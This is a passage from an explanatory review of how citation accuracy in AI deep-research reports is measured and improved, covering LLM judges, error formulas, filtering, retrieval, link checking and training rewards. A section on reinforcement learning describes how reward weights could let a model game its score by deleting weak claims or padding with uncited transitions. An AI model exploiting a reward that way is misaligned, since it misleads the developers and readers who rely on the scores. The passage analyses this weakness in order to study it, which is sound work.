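Wang and colleagues used LiveResearchBench, a set of 100 research tasks, to test 17 systems from 2025. They first tried having Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 give each report a single overall rating. Agreement with people was under 60% according to the paper and under 50% according to the team's conference slides. After judging a report good overall, the models tended to stop checking it for faults.

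Breaking the job into smaller questions worked better. To measure citation accuracy, a judge with web access groups the claims that share a link, then checks in order whether the link can be accessed, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claims. According to the slides, this matched people's judgments 87.1% of the time. To measure "citation association", which is whether claims have a suitable citation, the judges list every problem they can find. Agreement there was 85.9%.

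For the second figure, people reviewed 128 problems that the judges had flagged and agreed with about 110 of them. This shows that the judges are usually right when they flag a problem, but not how many uncited claims they miss. The slides don't include the number of citations people checked for the 87.1%.

The association score can also penalize long reports, because it takes off ten points for every two problems regardless of length. OpenAI's o3 deep research product scored 30.9 for association and 85.0 for coverage, while LangChain's open-source system, running on GPT-5, scored 77.2 and 65.3. This apparent trade-off between covering a subject and citing properly may partly reflect length, since o3 wrote much longer reports and so had more sentences in which to leave out a link.

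An automatic judge's agreement with people about whole reports doesn't show that it can check single citations. Du and colleagues' main human study for DeepResearch Bench tested the benchmark's scores for report quality. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that matched people's preferences in 69 of 80 comparisons between two reports. A judge could get many citations wrong and still match people's preferences this often, because people also prefer reports for their coverage, reasoning and clarity.

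### Does the judge need to be an expensive model?

Checking a long report can take hundreds of requests to the judge, so its price matters. In July 2026, Leung and colleagues compared eight judges on one artificial report covering 25 topics, including Amtrak and penguins. They planted errors in about 60% of its claims, using 19 methods such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or linking to a page on another subject. The source supports the statement in only 18.4% of the report's 624 statement-source pairs.

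The table gives each judge's F1 score for identifying good citations. Costs are relative to the cheapest model.

| Judge | Relevance (F1) | Support (F1) | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 9 |
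| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 | 1 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance at about a twenty-third of the cost of Opus 4.6. On support, the margins of error for all eight judges overlap, so Leung and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate them. But the margins are wide, and because every judge marked the same pairs, comparing their verdicts pair by pair might reveal real differences.

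Two judges with similar F1 scores can make different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of the good citations, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47%. Calculations from their F1 scores suggest that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about 14% of the bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. GPT-5.4-mini would suit someone who wants to keep good sources, and GPT-OSS-120B would suit someone who must keep bad ones out.

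The answer key is a weak point. A panel of six language models labeled every pair, and a human reviewer then checked the labels and settled the 378 that the panel disagreed on. The panel included GPT-5-mini, which came first on relevance, and Opus 4.6, which came first on support. On the disputed labels, GPT-5-mini kept its lead on relevance, but Opus fell behind GPT-5.4-mini on support. The reviewer had also seen the panel's answers, which may have biased the key toward them, as may have happened at TREC. The study is still good evidence that a cheap judge can compete with an expensive one, but it doesn't reliably show which judge is best.

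### When the experts are wrong

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct or nearly correct. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on the harder task of deciding whether claims in research reports are correct according to the wider literature. This differs from checking citation support because a cited page can support a claim that later research has overturned.

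In one study, specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked claims in reports on questions from their own fields. The reports included 143 claims with known answers, and the specialists knew that there would be hidden tests. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of those 143 claims correctly.

The researchers then had AI agents check the same claims. When an agent disagreed with the current label, it gave its evidence, and a specialist decided whether that was stronger than the reasons for the label. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round, 85.3% after two and 90.9% after three, with a better agent each time. In the first round, specialists switched to the agent's answer 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the agent was right, and 17% of the time when they had been right and the agent was wrong.

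The 60.8% mainly shows that specialists often miss a plausible error in a long report. It doesn't mean that experts get four in ten ordinary claims wrong, because the researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 claims. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Some of the later gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

The researchers' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, searches for relevant documents, summarizes them and then asks detailed questions about each. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, while the best of the older fact-checking programs reached 58.5%. These scores cover all 621 test claims, not just the 143 with known answers, so they can't be compared directly with the specialists' 90.9%. Versions of DeepFact-Eval also supplied the evidence in two of the three rounds that produced the final labels, which could tilt those labels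 in its favor. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces that to $0.21 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

If human labels contain errors, the rate at which a judge agrees with people isn't its accuracy. Suppose people label 90% of citations correctly and a judge agrees with them on 87.1%. The judge would be right about 97% of the time if it corrected all of their mistakes, but only 77% of the time if it repeated them all. Carefully rechecking the disagreements, as was done at TREC and in *DeepFact*, narrows this range but can't find the errors that people and the judge share.

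Labels written by a model deserve even more caution. Jeong had a language model write reference answers to the biomedical questions and then checked their citations. Nearly all led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers didn't support the claim they were cited for.

### What judge errors do to a score

Suppose a system writes 100 statement-source pairs and 80 are good. The judge wrongly rejects 15% of the good pairs and wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ones. It therefore passes 68 of the 80 good pairs and 2 of the 20 bad ones, and reports an accuracy of 70%. In general:

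reported accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − wrongful rejection rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × wrongful acceptance rate

With these error rates, the reported accuracy is 10 percentage points plus three quarters of the true accuracy. The two are equal only when the true accuracy is 40%. The reported figure is too low for systems above that level and too high for those below it, and a real gap of 8 points between two systems appears as 6.

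The judge's errors can change the ranking only if its error rates differ between systems. Suppose a second system has a true accuracy of 75% but stays close to the wording of its sources, so the judge wrongly rejects only 5% of its good pairs. Its reported accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 74%, which puts it ahead of the better system's 70%. At these error rates, the second system would rank higher even if its true accuracy were only 71%.

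Wrongly rejected citations could distort comparisons between narrow and broad reports. An automatic judge has more chances to reject a good citation in a report that combines sources and takes figures from long PDFs than in one that paraphrases a few web pages. Automatic scores may therefore exaggerate how much accuracy a system loses by drawing on more sources. No study covered here has measured wrongful rejections separately for the two kinds of report, so the size of the effect is unknown.

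Someone who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − wrongful acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − wrongful rejection rate − wrongful acceptance rate)

For the first system, this gives (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75, or 80%. But the rates have to come from people checking a sample of that system's own citations, because rates from an artificial report full of planted errors may not apply.

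Changing the judge can move scores even more. At the error rates Leung and colleagues found, a system whose true accuracy is 80% would score about 68% with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and about 43% with GPT-OSS-120B. Switching from the first judge to the second would lower the system's score by about 25 points even if its reports stayed the same.

DeepResearch Bench adopted a new judge of report quality in May 2026, which raises the same problem. If a newer system scores higher under the new judge, the system may be better, or the new judge may give higher scores in general. Scoring the same old reports with both judges would show how much the change of judge affects the scores. For citations, this also requires saved copies of the cited pages, because the live pages may have changed since the first check.

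## How can a system cite widely and still cite accurately?

Any system can raise its citation accuracy by deleting the citations it is least sure of, but this also removes some correct ones. More useful methods raise accuracy without that loss, for example by searching a better library or training the model to cite. Knowing what deletion alone can achieve helps to tell the two kinds of method apart.

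### Deleting the least certain citations

Suppose a system writes 100 statement-source pairs, 75 of them good, and gives each pair a confidence score from 0 to 1. Software then deletes every pair that scores below a cutoff. These figures are invented:

| Cutoff | Pairs kept | Good pairs kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 55 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 29 | 97% |

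A cutoff of 0.5 removes 13 bad pairs and 7 good ones. Raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 removes only 4 more bad pairs but 26 more good ones.

On a graph of accuracy against pairs kept, the four rows form a curve, and changing the cutoff only moves the system along it. A method improves the whole curve if it lets the system keep more pairs at the same accuracy. With better confidence scores, this system might keep 75 pairs instead of 60 at 92% accuracy.

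Real filters also differ in how much they delete. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares several on 208 scientific claims. AttrScore-3B, a small model, accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones, while GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but rejected 92% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, AttrScore would keep 79 of the 100 pairs above, 85% of them accurate, and GPT-4o would keep 37, 94% of them accurate. The researchers chose AttrScore because they consider losing a genuine citation worse than doing an extra review. They had also picked its instructions using the same claims, so its figures are somewhat inflated.

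A confidence cutoff that barely reduces one system's citation coverage can cut another's by more than half. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), AI agents investigate cyberattacks and cite records as evidence. Removing every claim with a confidence below 0.9 left GPT-6 Astra with 99.3% of its original citation coverage, MiniMax-M3 with 81.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 46.4%. A model that loses almost no coverage may be reliable or merely overconfident, and this test doesn't show which.

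*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect fabricated references, shows two ways to keep false alarms low. Language models raised fewer false alarms when they declined to judge the references they were least sure of, but this meant judging fewer references. A tool called bibtex-updater wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine references whether or not it skipped the ones it couldn't verify, so its low rate came from how it works rather than from avoiding hard cases.

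### Citing only what the system retrieved

The surest way to prevent invented links is to stop the model from writing links. Tay describes a method that academic tools may be using. The database gives every passage an identifier, and the model cites a passage by writing only its identifier after a sentence. Code then looks up the identifier and inserts the full reference. If the model makes up an identifier, the lookup fails and the software catches the error before a reader sees it.

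A web assistant can apply the same rule to pages. The developer interfaces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return the search tool's links separately from the model's text, so software can compare the two. But a link in the search results may not work. Some of the ExpertQA links that Rao and colleagues took from this data failed to open. A stricter rule would allow only pages that the system had opened successfully. Rao and colleagues recommend restricting links to visited pages, but they did not test this restriction.

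This rule narrows coverage somewhat, because the system can no longer cite a page that appeared only in a search extract or in its training data. It also doesn't ensure that a cited page supports the claim, since the model can still attach a real page to the wrong sentence.

Hirsch and colleagues improved both citation precision and recall by giving the writing agent original extracts instead of another agent's notes.

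### Searching a library of papers

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, built a research assistant around a library of 45 million open-access papers, divided into passages of 250 words. It works in four steps:

1. A search model finds the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question. The system adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar and a web search limited to academic sites.
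2. A reranker picks the best ten passages for a question that needs several papers, with no more than three from any one paper.
3. A language model writes a draft and up to three comments on how to improve it. If a comment points out missing material, the system searches again before revising.
4. The model looks for statements that need a citation but lack one, and adds a supporting passage.

The web search lets the system use sources outside its library, but the model still writes from passages the system retrieved. The limit of three passages per paper also helps keep the range of sources broad, because one long review can't fill all ten places.

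The table gives the combined score for citation precision and recall (F1, out of 100) on questions that take several papers to answer. The first three rows use the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The last row uses a small version of Llama 3.1 that the researchers trained on the system's outputs.

| Version | Computer science | Mixed subjects | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
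| GPT-4o with the library | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o in the full system | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| Small trained model in the full system | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |

When GPT-4o cited from memory, it invented 78% to 90% of its references, which explains most of the first row. The library made the biggest difference for GPT-4o, and the feedback and citation checks added 6 to 22 points.

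The answers also became more complete. On the computer science questions, for which experts had listed the essential content, GPT-4o scored 45.0 from memory, 52.4 with the library and 57.7 in the full system. This is only indirect evidence of breadth, because the researchers didn't measure source coverage against a reference list. But the citations improved without a loss of content, which wouldn't have happened if the system had simply deleted its weak statements. The cost rose from about half a cent to five cents per question.

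Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the OpenScholar paper. Ai2's next system, ScholarQA, grew into the report writer in Asta. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists newer results for ScholarQA, running on a Claude Sonnet model, on questions about scientific literature. ScholarQA scored 92.4% on citation precision and 81.2% on citation recall, while OpenAI's deep research product scored 77.4% and 43.1%. Their content scores were close, at 88.1 for ScholarQA and 91.5 for OpenAI's product.

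Ai2 developed both ScholarQA and this test, so the test may favor ScholarQA's approach. ScholarQA also loses its advantage outside science. On DeepResearch Bench, which covers general research questions, its reports scored 36.1 for quality, while OpenAI's scored 46.9. A closed library improves the trade-off between breadth and accuracy only for questions that the library can answer.

### Choosing the quotations first

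Most systems write a sentence and then attach a source to it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order. The model first copies relevant extracts from the sources, and software checks that each one appears there. The model then groups the extracts that belong in the same sentence and writes one sentence from each group.

For the bike lane report, the model might select "340 cyclist injuries" and "224 cyclist injuries" from the city's reports for 2015 and 2020. It would group these extracts and write that injuries fell from 340 to 224. The sentence would cite both extracts because the model wrote it from them, and a reader could check the figures without reading either report.

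The researchers tested an early Gemini model on answering questions and summarizing several documents. They compared the method with a standard approach, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. People judged whether the citations supported the text and timed how long checking them took, and software counted the sentences without citations.

| Measure | Questions, standard | Questions, quotations first | Summaries, standard | Quotations first, summaries |
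|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Sentences without a citation | 26.9% | 0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Average time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

For questions, the method improved both accuracy and the share of sentences with a citation. The improvement may be larger than the table suggests, because the 87.6% for standard answers probably leaves out uncited sentences. If more than a quarter of the sentences in those answers had no citation, at most 73% of all their sentences could have had support. The method's answers were slightly less helpful, scoring 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.7 for the standard answers.

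Support fell by more than nine points for summaries. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the model occasionally added details from outside the extracts, mostly from the surrounding text. About 42% of the sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing detail was frequently in the same or a neighboring sentence of the source. A short extract is also a harder test than a whole document, which is more likely to contain the missing detail. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from citing short extracts, which take half as long to check.

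Quotation-first writing needs several calls to the model, so it is slower and costs more. It also can't fix a poor search, because it can only select from the documents it receives.

### Citing while writing or afterward

Saxena and colleagues compared citing during writing with adding citations to a finished draft. They used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for seven of the eight methods and tested the methods on up to four datasets. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain general questions, REASONS covers scientific papers, and FEVER contains single claims to verify.

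Coverage in this study is the share of the known correct citations that appear in the response. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, so it isn't the same as citation accuracy. These are the results for the most elaborate method of each kind:

| Dataset | Correctness, during | Coverage, during | Correctness, afterward | Coverage, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
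| LongBench-Cite | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |

(The paper's text gives 75% for FEVER where its table gives 77%.)

The trade-off was clearest on FEVER, where citing during writing gave very accurate citations but only about a quarter of those needed. On ALCE, adding citations afterward was about twice as good on both accuracy and coverage. On the other two datasets, the methods differed mainly in coverage.

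The researchers also tested a simpler version of each approach that used ordinary retrieval, which makes eight comparisons in all. Adding citations afterward gave higher coverage in all eight and lower correctness in six, though in three of those six the loss was only about a point. The evidence that it widens coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always reduces accuracy.

The paper defines recall and coverage almost identically, but for citing during writing on FEVER, it reports 88% recall and 27% coverage. The researchers may have calculated recall only for claims that received a citation. If so, the 94% for correctness applies only to the minority of claims that the system cited, which are like the pairs that pass a high cutoff.

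Retrieval often improved both correctness and coverage. When the model cited sources as it wrote, adding retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage from 50% to 70%. Saxena and colleagues call these gains consistent, but for citations added after writing on ALCE, retrieval lowered correctness from 88% to 34%.

Two library specialists also checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. When citations were added after writing, every claim had adequate support in 78% of responses, but 37% of responses contained a citation that was fabricated or came from outside the reference set. When citations were added during writing, the figures were 69% and 41%, so neither approach was reliable with this model.

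A citation added after a sentence is written may point to a page that supports the sentence but wasn't its source. Some methods try to avoid this by using the model's internal signals to trace the draft back to its sources. One such signal is the model's attention patterns, which indicate how strongly it weighted each part of the input. *C²-Cite* notes that this tracing requires extra computation. Tracing could reveal a cited source that had no influence on the text, but it can't find sources that the system never read.

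### Checking whether the links open

Dead links are the easiest fault to fix once the report is finished. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that requests each address and labels it as live, stale, likely hallucinated or unknown. The "unknown" label covers any unclear result, such as a site that blocks automated visitors.

Three models had urlhealth as a tool while answering 435 ExpertQA questions. Each model could check its links, replace the bad ones and check again.

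| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with it | Links per question with it | Unknown links with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 11.1 | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 9.7 | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 18.4 | 20.2% |

These are large improvements for an 83-line program, but the final rates are a little optimistic. When Rao and colleagues visited a sample of unknown links with a real browser, 11% were dead. If that also holds for the unknown links in the final answers, the true share of dead links is probably between 1% and 3%. A more detailed table in the paper lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as stale or likely hallucinated, perhaps because the table includes links that the model later removed.

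It isn't clear how the tool affected coverage. Without the tool, GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question on the full ExpertQA set, so the model may have become much more selective with it. But those 46.4 links included search results that the model might never have cited. The other two models' averages fell much less, from 10.7 to 9.7 for Gemini and from 28.3 to 18.4 for Claude.

A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 hallucinated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of links weren't live. Software can prevent this by deleting flagged links automatically instead of leaving the decision to the model.

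A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the statement, as Onweller and colleagues often found. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the replacement links supported their statements. A reader would notice a dead link at once, but if a model replaces it with any page on the topic, the error takes several minutes to find.

A system can also check whether its sources support its statements and repair the statements that fail. Chaganti's repairs raised support by over 20 points but reduced source coverage, so they mostly traded breadth for accuracy. To avoid that loss, the system would have to search for a better source before deleting anything.

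Changing only the faulty sentence is also safer than having the model revise the whole report. When Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's research agent to revise its own reports, the new versions averaged 7 fewer supported claims and 11 fewer citations.

### Rewarding good citations in training

Apart from the small OpenScholar model, all the methods so far change the system around a model. Developers can also train the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports on the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write like the higher-scoring reports. The formula for this score, or reward, determines what the model learns to do.

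Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepRubric-8B, with this reward:

reward = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The content score measures how well the report meets a list of requirements, seven on average. The citation score has two parts:

citations = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × citation format

claim score = F1 of the claim's recall and precision

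An LLM judge sets the recall and precision of each claim:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, with full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, with partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, with an irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs a citation but has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs no citation and has none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original bike lane report has ten statements that need a citation, and seven of them have full support, so its average claim score is 0.7. Deleting the bad links wouldn't help, because a claim that needs a citation scores 0 without one. Rewarding only precision would give full marks to a report with no citations, while under a reward for recall alone, the model could attach a dozen sources to every sentence in case one supports it.

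The weights matter as much as the formula. Deleting the three weak statements would raise the average claim score from 0.7 to 1 and add 0.036 to the total reward. If the report then missed one of seven equal content requirements, it would lose 0.071, so the total reward would fall. If the developers swapped the weights for content and citations, the deletion would add 0.09 and each missed requirement would subtract only 0.029. The model would then gain by deleting the statements even if the report missed three requirements, so training would push it toward short, safe reports with few citations.

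A reward can also encourage padding. If it gave credit for every supported citation, the model could score higher by splitting one fact into three sentences. DeepRubric limits this by giving no extra credit for the number of sources beyond six different ones. But its average includes sentences that need no citation, so adding ten harmless transitions to the bike lane report would raise the claim score from 0.7 to 0.85. The judge also appears to see all the sources for a claim together. If so, an irrelevant link doesn't lower the score when there is a good one beside it. These weaknesses follow from the formula, but Zhu and colleagues don't report whether the model exploited them, and they didn't test other weights.

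The table gives the results on the scientific literature questions. DR Tulu-8B is another small research model, with a similar reward.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 53.7% | 40.3% | 42.8 |
| DeepRubric-8B after imitating examples | 83.9% | 61.4% | 78.4 |
| DeepRubric-8B after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% | 86.4 |
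| DR Tulu-8B after 1,000 steps | 90.6% | 76.1% | 84.8 |
| DR Tulu-8B after 1,900 steps | 88.6% | 73.7% | 89.6 |

Training improved citations and content together, without trading one for the other. The model gained 38 points in citation precision, about 30 of them from learning to imitate GPT-5.1's work on 200 questions before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then added about 8 points of precision and 11 of recall. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version without the citation reward, so some of that later gain may come from other parts of the reward formula.

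DR Tulu's results suggest that longer training can also improve a model's content while making its citations less accurate. Between training steps 1,000 and 1,900, its content score rose by almost 5 points, while its citation precision and recall each fell by about 2. The declines are small enough to be chance, but they would be expected if the model kept adding content after running out of the claims that were easiest to support.

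## How many citations does a reader need, and how accurate must they be?

The right balance between breadth and accuracy depends on how much a good citation helps the reader and how much harm a bad one does. Someone who wants a few good papers to start reading can put up with some bad links, but a lawyer about to repeat a report's claims in court can't.

### When is another citation worth adding?

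Suppose a good citation gains the reader v, a bad one costs c, and the next citation has a chance p of being good. For a reader who relies on it without checking:

expected gain = p × v − (1 − p) × c

The gain is positive when:

p > c ÷ (v + c)

If a bad citation does three times as much harm as a good one does good (c = 3v), the accuracy threshold for extra citations is 75%. In the June 2025 DeepResearch Bench scores, Gemini's reports had 102 more citation pairs than Perplexity's, with a marginal accuracy of 78%, which is above the threshold. Measured in units of v, those pairs add 80 in benefit and 66 in harm, for a net gain of 14. OpenAI's reports had 18 more pairs than Perplexity's, but their marginal accuracy was only 54%. They add about 9.5 in benefit and 24.5 in harm, for a net loss of 15.

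Gemini only just passes, because its marginal accuracy could be as low as 75%, and at that level the extra citations would not benefit the reader.

This rule applies to the accuracy of the extra citations, not the report's overall accuracy. About 78% of all citations in OpenAI's reports were good, which is above the threshold, but the accuracy of the extra ones was far below it.

A citation is also less valuable when it repeats another, as with the forty copies of Port Arden's press release. If citing a copy is worth a tenth as much as citing the first page but does the same harm when it's wrong, the threshold rises from 75% to 97%.

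A system with reliable confidence scores could use this threshold as its cutoff for deleting citations.

### Different uses, different thresholds

The costs in this table are rough guesses, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Use | Assumed cost of a bad citation | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| List of candidates for a systematic review | 0.01v | 1% |
| First orientation in a field | 0.5v | 33% |
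| Report whose claims the reader will repeat | 3v | 75% |
| Legal brief | 100v | 99% |

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question and combine the results. For *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) looked for studies of how often medical papers misrepresent their sources. They screened 5,094 database records, read 52 reports in full and kept 18, or 0.35% of the records. Such a low share of relevant records was acceptable because a glance at the title and abstract is enough to reject most records.

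They accept this because a missed study can change the result. The 18 new studies and 28 from an earlier review had an average error rate of 16.9%. But the average was 21.5% for the 24 studies that reported how many quotations they had checked and 12.7% for the other 22, so a search that found mostly one group would have given a noticeably different result. An AI system that finds a fifth to a quarter of the experts' sources is therefore far from thorough enough to do this search alone, though it might find a study that the database search missed.

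A legal brief needs far fewer sources, but all of them have to be sound. If a brief cites ten cases and each has a 95% chance of being real and relevant, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are. At 99% each, the chance is about 90%. One invented case can discredit the whole brief. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports of AI hallucinations in court filings, including an April 2026 report about a top law firm. The lawyer still has to search broadly, because a later ruling may have overturned a case that looks perfect, but the brief doesn't have to list everything the lawyer read.

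A newcomer to a field mostly needs the main ideas and a few varied places to start. This use is very common. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed queries to the research assistant Asta from February to August 2025. Broad exploration of a topic accounted for 61% of users' first queries and 53% of those after their tenth. A bad link wastes a minute or two of a newcomer's time, but a bad citation may do more harm than it seems to, because newcomers are the readers least able to notice that a source doesn't support the report's claim.

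### Paying with time instead

Checking every citation catches most of the bad ones but takes a long time. If each check takes two minutes, the 35 citations in a typical Perplexity report from June 2025 take about 70 minutes. The 137 in a Gemini report take about four and a half hours, which is hard to justify for a document that a machine wrote in minutes.

Two minutes per citation may be an overestimate. In the test of quotation-first writing, participants took an average of 22 to 59 seconds to check a citation, but they didn't have to search a long web page for the evidence. Even at 35 seconds each, checking 137 citations would take 80 minutes.

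If checking one citation costs k, and the reader discards it when it turns out to be bad, the gain becomes:

gain with checking = p × v − k

Suppose a good citation is worth five minutes of the reader's time and a check takes two, so k = 0.4v.

| Extra citations | Gain if the reader trusts them | Gain if the reader checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's (78% good) | 0.12v | 0.38v |
| OpenAI's (54% good) | −0.84v | 0.14v |

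Citations too inaccurate to trust can still be useful when checked. Whether they are worth adding depends heavily on how many readers check them.

### Do readers open the sources?

Most of the time they don't.

| Setting | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI Overview | March 2025 | Visits with a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| ChatGPT on US desktop computers | October 2024 to July 2025 | Sessions that led to an outside website | 5.4% |
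| Asta's cited reports | February to August 2025 | Reports with a click through to a paper | About 4% to 5.5% |
| Experiment with a chatbot | March 2024 | Answers with a check of at least one citation | 9.8% |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google shows above some search results, and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. This last figure may be slightly low, because the researchers recorded only the first three cited sources and collected the pages in April, after the searches had happened.

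*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside site. Comparing this figure with ChatGPT use is rough because many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search and so may have no source to open. But about three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months.

Researchers using Asta presumably care more about sources than the average person searching Google, but they also rarely clicked through to a paper. Some may not have needed to, because clicking a citation in Asta first opens a card with the supporting extract. Use of these extracts rose by 27% between a person's first and fourth queries, though people who like checking sources may also be more likely to come back for a fourth query.

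People often skip the sources even when their task is to judge the answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%, yet average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems. The sample was tiny, but a larger experiment had a similar result. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), 394 people used a conversational search tool with one of five layouts, and most never clicked a source.

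Professionals also check citations selectively. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said they lacked time to check every reference. They started with the citations behind the most important claims, such as a claimed gap in earlier research that the paper is meant to fill.

### Do readers reward citations they haven't checked?

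In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and voted for the better one. They collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209, so a one-unit lead on the paper's normalized scale raises an otherwise evenly matched answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 55%. An LLM judge then checked the citations in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29).

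These are correlations, and fuller answers often have more citations of both kinds, so people may have liked the fullness. The result still fits Liu and colleagues' 2023 finding that people rated the search engine with the least accurate citations as the most useful.

An earlier experiment is better evidence about cause, because the researchers assigned citations at random. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each short answer. Each person saw no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant links, from a web search for the answer, and others got random links, from somebody else's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, though less than when they were relevant. When people checked random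 citations, they trusted those answers about as much as answers with none.

Experts are harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar voting site where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, and they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as:

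diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Ten citations score 3.3 if each goes to a different source and 0 if they all go to the same one. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance. A smaller set of 169 comparisons showed the same pattern with larger effects.

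This is also a correlation, but it suggests that experts want different sources and dislike repeated links. The four language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges also favored diverse sources, but they didn't consistently mark answers down for having more citations. A developer who trains a system on ordinary users' votes or a language model's preferences could therefore reward citations that experts don't want.

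### How often do people misrepresent their sources?

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a passage in which Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warns that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". Since the 1980s, researchers have been measuring how often cited sources don't support the claims attached to them. They call each case a quotation error, whether or not the text quotes the source word for word.

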